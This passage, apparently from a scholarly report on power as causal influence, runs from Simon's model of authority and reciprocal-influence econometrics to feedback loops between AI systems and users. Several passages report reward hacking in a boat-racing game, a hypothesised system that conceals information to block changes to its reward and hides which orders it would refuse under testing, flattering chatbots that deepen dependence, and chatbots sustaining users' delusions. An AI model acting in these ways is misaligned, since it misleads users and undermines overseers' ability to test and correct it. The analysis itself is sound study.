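Mueller's main evidence comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, where almost everything ran by rule except when machines broke down. Only the mechanics could repair them, and blueprints for the machines kept disappearing from the factory. The machine operators had to make up lost time, so they depended on the mechanics, whom the supervisors could not control. The case connects uncertainty with power, but the mechanics' monopoly of skill explains at least part of their power. If the machines had broken down every Tuesday at noon, the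 operators would still have depended on the mechanics so long as nobody else could do the repairs.

### AI systems that take instructions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI system to writing a contract. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which scores what the system does, and the system learns to score highly. A perfect reward function would resemble a complete contract, which covers every action in every circumstance. Neither is normally possible. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to list the right reward for each.

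Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people may deliberately leave a contract incomplete because they expect to know more later, and that designers may put off decisions about rewards for the same reason. This is close to Simon's case for employment, though they cite him for his work on the limits of human reasoning and do not use his 1951 model. Their comparison could be extended to a developer who cannot list every useful task and instead trains a model to accept instructions later, within limits that would be the model's zone of acceptance.

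AI companies now write down the limits they intend for their models' obedience. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules rank above the instructions of developers who build products on the model, which rank above those of users. Text that a model finds in a web page or a file has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses the analogy of employment. It says Claude should treat the business deploying it much like a relatively trusted manager, and follow reasonable instructions even when the business gives no reason for them. Following instructions in this way is very nearly what Simon meant by accepting authority. The constitution also lists things that Claude should never do, whoever asks, such as helping to create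 weapons capable of mass casualties.

These documents describe the zones that the companies want. A model's actual zone depends on how it responds, and a long record of carrying out ordinary requests leaves its limits as uncertain as the subordinate's. To find those limits, testers have to give it instructions that it ought to refuse. They also need to know how it interprets the instructions it accepts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. People would not normally read it as requiring delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, because law and custom fill in the missing terms. This problem does not arise in Simon's model, where both parties already know what each task is.

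The comparison between Claude and an employee fails on pay and the freedom to leave. A worker demands more money for a wider zone of acceptance, and she can quit, so her acceptance is some evidence that the arrangement suits her. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude is not paid, cannot quit as a person can and does not consent as a person does. Claude's acceptance of an instruction is therefore not the same kind of evidence.

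Training makes a deeper difference. Simon took the worker's costs as given before the contract. Employers do shape what their staff care about, and Simon himself wrote about how employees come to identify with an organisation, but a developer can train an AI model's dispositions before it receives any instructions. Suppose that training reduced the AI's cost of performing task C from 9 to zero. The surplus from a zone of A, B and C would rise from 5.5 to 10, and under Simon's model the zone should now include C, even if C did great harm to outsiders, because only the two parties' satisfactions count in *T*. An argument for limiting what AI systems accept therefore has to include harm to users and outsiders, which the 1951 model leaves out.

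Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe another difference between human agents and AI systems. A human agent has her own interests, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the two share it. But the reward the designer wrote may differ from what the designer wanted, and the system may then earn a high reward in ways that harm people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a more advanced system that predicts people will rewrite its reward and withholds information to prevent this. Such a system might accept every order in a test while concealing which orders it would later refuse. An employer can face the same problem with an employee who plans to leave.

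### People who follow advice from AI systems

Simon's definition also applies when a person accepts an AI system's answer without judging it. Watching people use correct answers cannot establish that they do this, because they might have checked the answers and agreed. The subordinate's willingness to work in a backlog could not establish authority for the same reason. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave avoided this problem by making the assistant give wrong answers at random.

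Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They chose to consult it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Payment for correct answers, together with feedback, changed overall performance but did not remove this pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

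The fall of 15 points is the stronger evidence of acceptance without judgment. Someone who judged each answer on its merits might gain nothing from a wrong one, but should not do much worse than she would alone. The fall does not measure authority exactly, because some participants may have checked the answers and found a bad argument convincing, which would be persuasion in Simon's sense. It also does not show where the zone ends, since participants had little to lose on a puzzle and might examine advice about surgery or their savings more carefully. To find the limits, an experimenter would have to vary how implausible the advice was and how much participants stood to lose by following it.

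Shaw and Nave do not make the comparison with Simon's subordinate, and it is a loose one. The assistant pays no wage and cannot dismiss anyone. People probably defer to it because it saves effort and is often right, and what they do with its answers may affect how its developers train it. Users can also leave far more easily than employees can. By Arrow's reasoning, that should keep the assistant's authority narrow, but this freedom protects users only if they notice bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, using the assistant made participants more confident in their answers, even when it had misled them.

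## What happens to the definition when influence runs both ways?

A manager who requests overtime probably notices how much his subordinate does. He may ask for more if she often stays late and stop asking if she rarely does, so each affects the other's behaviour. Such reciprocal influence is common between teachers and pupils, buyers and sellers, and AI systems and the people whose choices they learn from. Simon's definition of power as a one-way causal relation seems to exclude it.

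### No order inside a loop

Let *H* be the overtime the subordinate works and *R* the overtime the manager requests, both measured as hours above or below a normal week. Suppose that

$$H = 0.5R + u$$

$$R = 0.2H + v$$

As in the earlier example, the subordinate works half the hours the manager requests. But now each extra hour she works also leads him to ask for another 12 minutes. The term *u* stands for everything else that affects her hours, such as an unpaid bill, and *v* for everything else that affects his requests, such as a customer's complaint. Statisticians call these terms shocks. Over the week, they settle on figures that satisfy both equations.

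Even if we know the shocks, we can only solve these equations together, because each contains both *H* and *R*. So Simon's procedure puts *H* and *R* in one block, with neither before the other. If power requires coming earlier in the ordering, neither person has power over the other, even though she would stay half an hour longer for every extra hour he requested.

March accepted this consequence in 1955. Baldwin (1978), in *Power and Social Exchange*, quotes March's claim that "the statement that A influences B excludes the possibility that B influences A". March knew about loops, though. He called a system a "closed loop" if we can trace a chain of relationships from one variable through others and back to the first, and an "open loop" if we can't. His example of a closed loop came from voting research. How people intend to vote affects which party's account of the economy they hear, and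 that account affects how well they think the economy is doing, which in turn affects how they intend to vote. But when he discussed a president's influence on a congressman, he set aside for the moment the possibility that the congressman had earlier prompted the president's announcement.

March also excluded wholly self-contained systems, in which the variables inside the system determine everything. Without the shocks, the office would be such a system. Its equations would be *H* = 0.5*R* and *R* = 0.2*H*, and their only solution is that both are zero, so nothing would ever change and nobody could observe any influence. With the shocks, the office is a closed loop but not a self-contained system. The same is true of most reciprocal influence between people, because outside factors such as bills and customers also affect them. March's exclusion therefore rules out less than it seems to.

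### What has to be one-way

Baldwin thought much of the confusion came from neglecting the scope of power. A may get B to play the piano, while B gets A to rake the yard. These are two causal claims about different acts, and each can run in only one direction. Baldwin cites Jack Nagel, who distinguished asymmetry in a social relation from asymmetry among the variables in a model, and held that only the second is part of what power means.

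This deals with the piano and the yard, but not with the office, where the variables themselves affect each other. The manager's request changes her hours and also depends on them. This loop contains two one-way effects, and we can isolate either by intervening to remove the other. If head office takes over the requests, Simon's procedure puts the request first and her hours second, and the effect is 0.5. If head office instead fixes her hours, say by locking the building at a set time, the procedure puts her hours first and his request second, and the effect is 0.2.

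Because influence can run both ways, the definition of power can't require asymmetry. We can no longer say that the manager's power over the subordinate rules out the subordinate's power over the manager. But we can still treat power as causation, since both causal claims can be true at once. Simon could also keep his ordering if he applied it after an intervention.

Other writers tried to keep the asymmetry by defining power as an imbalance. The sociologist Peter Blau held that mutual influence of equal strength indicates a lack of power. Baldwin's counterexample was nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each country apparently restrained the other. Blau's rule also makes interdependence look like independence. If both effects in the office example were 0.5, the difference between them would be zero, just as it would be if the manager and the subordinate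 ignored each other. Finding an imbalance also requires a common unit. Both effects in the office can be measured in hours, but nobody has a unit for comparing piano playing with yard work.

It is less clear whether all of the weaker party's influence on the stronger counts as power. In 1968 Nagel suggested that threats and rewards indicate the weaker party's power, because the weaker party's reluctance makes them necessary. By 1975, Baldwin reports, Nagel had dropped this view, in keeping with his own narrower definition of power as the effect of a person's preferences. If a subordinate's long hours lead her boss to ask more of her, and she hates this, she influences his requests but has no power over them in Nagel's later sense.

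### Why the records mislead

Now suppose that an analyst has years of records of *H* and *R* and wants to recover 0.5 and 0.2. Let the two shocks be independent of each other and equally variable. Substituting each equation into the other gives

$$H = \frac{u + 0.5v}{0.9} \qquad R = \frac{0.2u + v}{0.9}$$

The 0.9 comes from the loop. If an unpaid bill leads the subordinate to work an extra hour, the manager asks for 0.2 hours more, so the subordinate works another 0.1 hours, and so on. The subordinate's total rises by 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/0.9, or about 1.11 hours.

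The analyst might regress *R* on *H*, which means finding the straight line that best predicts requests from hours worked. The slope of this line is the covariance of the two variables (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of *H*. If each shock has variance σ², then

$$\text{Cov}(H,R) = \frac{(0.2 + 0.5)\sigma^2}{0.81} = \frac{0.7\sigma^2}{0.81}$$

$$\text{Var}(H) = \frac{1.25\sigma^2}{0.81} \qquad \text{Var}(R) = \frac{1.04\sigma^2}{0.81}$$

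The slope for *R* on *H* is therefore 0.7/1.25 = 0.56, when her true effect on him is 0.2. The slope for *H* on *R* is 0.7/1.04, or about 0.67, when his true effect on her is 0.5. In many of the weeks when she works long hours, he had asked for more for reasons of his own, so the first slope counts requests that caused her long hours as effects of them.

In this case the analyst would at least be right that the manager has the larger effect. But if his shocks had twice the variance of hers, the slopes would be 0.80 for her effect on him and 0.59 for his effect on her, so she would appear more influential.

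More records wouldn't help us tell which way the influence runs. We would find the same variances and covariance if the manager ignored her hours and she worked 0.67 hours for each hour he requested, or if she ignored his requests and he asked for 0.56 hours more for each hour she worked. The shocks would have to be less equal in both cases, but the analyst doesn't observe them. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, these two models and the true one predict exactly the same records, so the records are consistent with power running from him to her, from her to him or both ways. Economists know this failure of identification well from markets, where price and quantity affect each other, and they call such models simultaneous equations.

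### Something that moves only one of them

The econometricians' standard remedy is to find an outside variable that directly affects one party and not the other. Let *C* be the number of evenings on which the subordinate has free childcare, and *K* the number of urgent orders that head office passes to the manager:

$$H = 0.5R + 0.9C + u$$

$$R = 0.2H + 1.8K + v$$

We then solve for *H* and *R* in terms of the outside variables. Economists call the result the reduced form:

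$$H = C + K + \text{shocks}$$

$$R = 0.2C + 2K + \text{shocks}$$

These coefficients are total effects, including the feedback between her hours and his requests. If childcare and urgent orders are unrelated to the shocks, ordinary regression can estimate all four. An evening of childcare raises her hours by 1 and his requests by 0.2. Childcare affects his requests only through her hours, so her effect on him is 0.2/1 = 0.2. An urgent order raises his requests by 2 and her hours by 1, so his effect on her is 1/2 = 0.5. The analyst can recover both effects from records, without anyone holding either person's behaviour fixed.

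Outside variables used in this way are called instruments, and the method works only if each one is correctly left out of one equation. Suppose the manager knows about the childcare and asks for an extra 0.18 hours for each free evening. An evening of childcare then raises her hours by 1.1 and his requests by 0.4, so the ratio is 0.36 instead of 0.2. With only one instrument for each effect, the records would not reveal the mistake.

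The sociologists Duncan, Haller and Portes applied this approach to friendship in *Peer influences on aspirations* (1968). Friends tend to have similar ambitions, but the similarity alone doesn't show who influences whom. They used data on 329 Michigan schoolboys and their best friends, in a model where each boy's ambition could depend on his friend's. To separate the two directions, they relied on characteristics such as a boy's intelligence, which they assumed could affect his friend's ambition only through his own ambition. They found positive influence in both directions.

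That assumption is open to doubt because boys choose their friends. Williams (1981), in *Peer Influence vs. Peer Selection*, criticised earlier research on peers for failing to separate influence from selection. If ambitious boys seek out clever friends, a friend's intelligence will be correlated with a boy's ambition even if neither boy affects the other. The friend's intelligence would then be related to the shocks, and the ratio would be wrong.

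### Time lags and experiments

Herman Wold, a Swedish statistician, preferred to get rid of the loop. He thought causality indispensable to all science, as he wrote in *Causality and Econometrics* (1954), which March cited, but he found simultaneous equations obscure as causal claims. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, proposed to interpret them through an underlying chain of causes, to which the simultaneous equations are an approximation or whose equilibrium they describe. Suppose that the manager makes a request each morning in the light of yesterday's overtime, and that the subordinate decides each evening how long to stay. For day *t*,

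$$R_t = 0.2H_{t-1} + v_t$$

$$H_t = 0.5R_t + u_t$$

Simon's procedure puts the acts in order of date, so reciprocal influence between two people becomes one-way influence from each act to the next. Yesterday's hours affect today's request, which affects today's hours, which affect tomorrow's request.

Ordinary regression on the daily records now gives 0.5 and 0.2, so long as the shocks on different days are unrelated. But an unpaid bill usually lasts more than a day. It keeps her late on Monday, which raises Tuesday's request, and it would keep her late on Tuesday whatever the request. The regression would then attribute some of the bill's effect to the request.

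The records also have to be as frequent as the reactions. A contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the 1960s, points out that short lags between cause and effect don't make a system one-way if the data are averages over a much longer period. If the office keeps only weekly totals, the analyst's model will again have influence running both ways. Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, treated the loop in such cases as a mistake in the form of the model and asked how much it distorts the estimates.

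It doesn't follow that only one-way systems can be causal. Basmann (1963), in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, attributed that claim to Wold and Strotz. He constructed a counterexample, a simultaneous model whose equations cannot form a one-way chain but whose relations are still causal. Iwasaki (1988), in *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure*, took a middle course by extending Simon's ordering to models that combine equations for change over time with equations for equilibrium. In an office, for example, the manager and the subordinate might settle the week's hours quickly while head office revised its targets slowly.

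Head office could instead run an experiment, which needs neither childcare nor daily records. It could set the requests at random and see how her hours respond, which would give 0.5. To find her effect on him, it would need a second experiment that varied her hours. Both experiments assume that the intervention does not change the other person's equation, but it might. For example, she may work fewer hours in response to a request if she knows it was set at random.

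The experimenter also has to decide whether to let the manager keep reacting to her. If head office raises his request by 1.8 hours and holds it there, she works 0.9 hours more. If head office presses him to add 1.8 hours but lets him keep reacting to her, he ends up requesting 2 hours more and she works 1 hour more. Both results are causal effects of what head office did, but only the second includes her influence on the manager, so the first is the right measure of his power over her.

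### The reflection problem

Loops are harder to untangle in groups, where each person responds to everyone else. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described what he called the reflection problem. Someone who didn't understand mirrors could watch a person and a reflection move together and not know which was moving the other. Similarly, an observer who sees individuals behaving like the rest of their group may be unable to tell whether the group is influencing them or they are influencing the group.

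Take a large class of pupils. Let *y* be the number of further years a pupil plans to spend in education and *z* the number of years the pupil's parents spent. A bar over a letter means the average for the class. A simple version of Manski's model is

$$y = \beta\bar{y} + \gamma\bar{z} + \eta z + e$$

where β is the influence of classmates' plans, γ the influence of classmates' parents, η the influence of the pupil's own parents and *e* a shock that averages out to zero over the class. If we average both sides and solve for the class's average plan, we get

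$$\bar{y} = \frac{\gamma + \eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar{z}$$

The average plan is simply a multiple of the parents' average schooling, so the two averages never vary separately. Substituting this into the pupil's equation gives

$$y = \eta z + \frac{\gamma + \beta\eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar{z} + e$$

We can estimate η and the fraction from data on many classes, but we cannot separate β from γ. Suppose η and the fraction are both 0.4. Pupils may influence one another's plans while other pupils' parents don't matter (β = 0.5, γ = 0), or other pupils' parents may matter while classmates' plans don't (β = 0, γ = 0.4). The data fit both accounts equally well, but the accounts have different implications for policy. A scholarship that directly added one year to every pupil's plans would end up adding two years to each if pupils influenced one another, and only one if they didn't.

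We could estimate β if we knew that γ was zero. Duncan and his colleagues made this kind of assumption about a friend's intelligence. It is hard to defend for a whole class, because the pupils' parents may run the school's clubs or give careers talks. Manski also pointed out that members of a group may behave alike because they share circumstances. Pupils with the same inspiring teacher might all plan to stay in education without influencing one another.

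### Loops that do not settle

So far the difficulties have been about evidence. The numbers 0.5 and 0.2 had a clear meaning whether or not the analyst could find them. But in some loops it is unclear what the causal effect would be. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) develops a general theory of models with loops. A set of structural equations without loops always has exactly one solution for given values of the outside variables, but a set with loops may have several solutions or none.

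Suppose two colleagues each stay late if the other does and go home otherwise. The equations describing their behavior have two solutions, since both may stay or both may go home. If head office orders either one to stay, the other will stay too, so each influences the other. But the equations don't determine whether the two would stay without the order, so they don't determine what difference the order makes.

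A pair of equations like those for the office has exactly one solution unless the two effects multiply to 1, and in the office they multiply to 0.1. If the subordinate always worked one hour more than the manager requested, and he always requested exactly the hours she worked, no pair of figures would satisfy both equations.

Bongers and colleagues point out that an intervention can also destroy a solution that existed before it. Suppose that the subordinate works whatever the manager requests plus a margin *M*, that he requests whatever she works, and that her margin shrinks as his requests grow:

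$$H = R + M \qquad R = H \qquad M = 10 - R$$

The only equilibrium is a request of 10 hours, 10 hours of work and no margin. If head office now orders her to keep the margin at one hour, there is no equilibrium, so we cannot say how much the order changes her equilibrium hours. In a model with dates, her hours would rise by one each time he catches up with her. So the causal definition of power applies to a loop only if the loop has a definite outcome both before and after the intervention, or if we describe how it unfolds over time.

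### Starting from mutual dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson made mutual dependence the basis of power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between people and not to a person. One party depends on another more heavily the more she wants something that the other can provide, and less heavily the more easily she can get it elsewhere. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, and proposed that it equals B's dependence on A. Since each party may depend on the other, he needed two equations:

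$$P_{ab} = D_{ba} \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

where *P*<sub>ab</sub> is A's power over B and *D*<sub>ba</sub> is B's dependence on A. He called the difference between *P*<sub>ab</sub> and *P*<sub>ba</sub> A's power advantage. Equal power gives neither party an advantage but, unlike Blau, Emerson denied that it cancels out. He compared two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two young men from Chicago who committed a murder together in 1924. Both relationships might be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had far more control over each other.

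Emerson thought that unequal relations tend to change, because the stronger party is tempted to use the advantage. His theory allows four changes that restore the balance, all of them possible in the office. The subordinate could come to care less about the job, find another employer who wants her, or act together with her colleagues so that the manager has nobody else to turn to. The manager could also come to value her work more. Emerson distinguished these changes from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes her values so that obeying hurts less. If the subordinate persuades herself that she enjoys working late, she suffers less but depends on the manager as much as before.

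This theory might explain numbers that the office model takes as given. Perhaps she works half of what he requests because she needs the job, and he adjusts his requests to her hours only a little because he could replace her. We could test this causal claim by seeing whether another job offer reduced the 0.5.

But Emerson's power is a potential rather than a causal effect in each direction, and it becomes visible only when one party demands something that the other doesn't want to give. The 0.2 does not measure the subordinate's power over the manager in this sense, because she demands nothing from him by staying late. To measure it, we would have to see what he would put up with if she demanded a raise. Baldwin's problem about units also applies to Emerson's power advantage. Emerson did not restrict power to any one kind of behaviour and offered no single way to measure it, so we would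 need a way to compare the overtime the manager can extract with the raise the subordinate can extract before we could subtract one party's power from the other's.

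## How do AI systems and the people who use them influence each other?

An online video platform recommends cookery videos, and some people start watching more of them. The platform trains its next model on what people watched, and that model recommends cookery more often. The platform and its users influence each other, as the manager and the subordinate do, but in steps. The system's outputs change what people believe or do, their behaviour becomes feedback or training data, and the developer uses that data to change the system.

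These loops differ in speed and reach. Within a conversation, a chatbot's underlying model usually stays the same, but it takes the conversation so far as input, including its own replies, so a remark can affect an answer many messages later. Retraining is slower, because a developer collects weeks or months of behaviour and builds a new version from it. One model can also learn from many people and then affect all of them. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) adds that habits people form with language models spread to other people, so the loop may reach someone who has never used one.

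How users influence an AI system depends on which behaviour the developer trains on. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that flattering, agreeable replies made users trust, prefer and depend on a chatbot more, according to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. A developer who trained on users' preferences would tend to get a more flattering model, even if no user had asked for one.

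### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. They let the data depend on the model, whereas machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ, and interpret this distribution as the result of an intervention that sets θ.

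When a firm retrains, it chooses the settings that would have made the smallest errors on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a piece of data *Z*, and 𝔼 is the average over the data that the current model produces. The new model then changes the data again. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

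Suppose the platform predicts how many minutes a day its users will watch cookery videos, and recommends more of them when it predicts more. Users watch for 10 minutes out of their own interest, plus half a minute for every minute predicted. Each month the platform predicts last month's average. If its first prediction is 0, users watch for 10 minutes, so it next predicts 10. They then watch for 15, so it predicts 15, then 17.5, and the predictions approach 20. A prediction of 20 is stable because users then watch for 10 + 10 = 20 minutes.

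Now the platform adds an autoplay feature that makes everyone watch for one minute more. In the first month people watch for 21 minutes. The platform then predicts 21 minutes, so they watch for 21.5, and viewing keeps rising towards 22. The feature adds 1 minute at first and 2 in the long run. In general, if each predicted minute adds ε minutes of viewing, with ε between 0 and 1, one extra minute eventually becomes 1/(1 − ε) minutes.

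Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In the general result, ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change. The number γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the platform minimises squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that each predicted minute adds less than a minute of viewing. If each predicted minute added a full minute, the predictions would rise by 10 every month and never settle.

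Retraining can also fail because the predictions keep swinging back and forth. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if every driver avoided whichever road a traffic forecast showed as busy.

The condition guarantees convergence, but some methods may settle without it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees to new settings by way of algorithms that minimise regret, which is the gap between their losses and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers strong influence directly. He assumes that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a song, doesn't depend on the model, and proves that suitably regularised retraining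 converges to the *direction* of that part. (Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's settings small.)

For instance, suppose that a song's popularity equals its quality plus twice its predicted popularity, and that the penalty shrinks each new prediction to a quarter of the popularity observed. The predictions for songs of quality 20 and 10 then approach 10 and 5. The better song's prediction is twice as high, as it should be, but the songs' actual popularity approaches 40 and 20, so half of it still comes from the predictions.

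Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data no matter when the firm deploys it. This excludes people whose tastes have changed because of earlier models. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the later research, describes extensions in which effects develop over time or people lose trust in a model after it has predicted badly.

### How much can a platform move people?

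Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this dependence into a measure of a firm's power. For each action *f* that the firm could take, they compare a person's data as they are, *z*(*u*), with the data that person would produce under the action, *z*<sub>f</sub>(*u*). They average the distance between the two over all the people in a population *U* and take the largest average that any available action could produce:

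$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

If the video platform now predicts 20 minutes of viewing and could predict anything from 0 to 30, its performative power over viewing is 10 minutes, because lowering the prediction to 0 would have the largest effect, a change of 10 minutes. An experiment that raised the prediction to 30 would change viewing by 5 minutes, which is only a lower bound on that power. The measure therefore describes an ability, as "power" does in this report, although it is made up entirely of causal effects. It depends on which actions we think the firm could take, and it covers actions at one point in time.

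Hardt and colleagues use performative power, a firm's ability to change people's behavior through its algorithm, to distinguish learning about people from steering them. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast shows the difference. Suppose the coin lands heads 62% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 66%, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads. But a forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should announce 74%. The coin then lands heads 68% of the time, so the forecast is six points too high, but the average error falls from 0.224 to 0.221 because the coin has become more predictable. A firm with little performative power can't gain much this way. In Hardt and colleagues' model, competition can reduce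 a firm's performative power to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes, much as Arrow expected an employer's authority to shrink when workers can easily leave.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied the measure to online search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how much a result's position affects traffic. The researchers wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them. Over five months they recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 participants, nearly all of them on Google.

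When the extension moved the top result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, a one-place drop, together with the adverts and boxes, reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, but the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain.

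Under every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results only by clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. Clicks still carried some information about quality, since Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did when moved there.

To combine all these searches, the researchers had to assume that rearranging the results of one search did not change how people behaved in later ones. They had reason to keep the changes small, because the Commission's file describes a similar experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week when the results became noticeably worse. Since they assumed that later searches were unaffected, they measured only a short-run effect. If Google demoted a site for years, users might learn to look further down the page or go elsewhere, and the site might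 close.

### From people to a machine and back to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an AI system and then to other people. They showed 50 participants arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

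Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for the same array, so they were not merely deferring to it, as people may defer to a chatbot's advice.

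The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias, its bias was 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, which was the best guess it could make.

In a parallel chain with people in place of the network, the bias did not grow. The final group answered "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, a difference well within chance (*P* = 0.48). The label also mattered, as people who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person answered "more sad" only 55.3% of the time in the last block. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, so interaction with AI does not always spread errors.

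Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. They showed participants its images of "financial managers", 85% of which depicted white men. Participants then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4% before they saw the images. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

The face experiment ran the feedback loop once, with different people at each stage. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or shrunk. They also did not test how long the bias lasted.

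### Do people's ideas become more alike?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed that people could become permanently confident in false beliefs because AI models keep learning those beliefs from them and repeating them back. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own earlier beliefs, so they count some evidence twice.

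Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. The group will reach the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

and otherwise it will not. As in Perdomo and colleagues' condition, what comes back round the loop has to be no larger than what went in. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give a product of 0.81, and the group finds the truth. Weights of 0.11 give 1.21, and in simulations such groups became certain of a false value. The result depends on people never noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues also point out that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from people, could pull the group back.

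They next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which also played an authority that summarised everyone's views. On all four topics they tried, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Because the same model played every part, the convergence may reflect how that model behaves more than how people do.

Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three version changes for which they had data. When they followed the heaviest users individually, the estimated effect of version changes was negative on all six measures but statistically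 significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (*p* = 0.07).

These results weakly support the full loop. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways, and the study doesn't show that users' earlier messages caused the relevant differences. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they are not certain why variety fell when versions changed.

### Long conversations

Some chatbot users have developed delusions during long conversations, such as the belief that they had made the chatbot sentient. Dohnány et al. proposed that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's statements in such cases. Alternatively, the chatbot may merely echo a delusion that would have developed anyway. An experiment that encouraged delusions would be unethical, so *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages donated by 19 people, many of them through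 a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them.

They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. About 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' did. They then estimated how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raised the chance of later delusional messages from each. A statistical model that included influence in both directions predicted the messages significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

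| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

The strengths are on the log-odds scale, where adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds of a delusional message by a fixed factor. The user's influence on the chatbot starts over four times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster and is the weaker of the two after about two turns. By then, the chatbot's influence on the user has fallen to about a seventh of its initial strength. Each speaker's influence on their own later messages lasts much longer, and the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences when averaged over whole conversations. These results suggest that users tend to start delusional exchanges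 and that chatbots help to keep them going.

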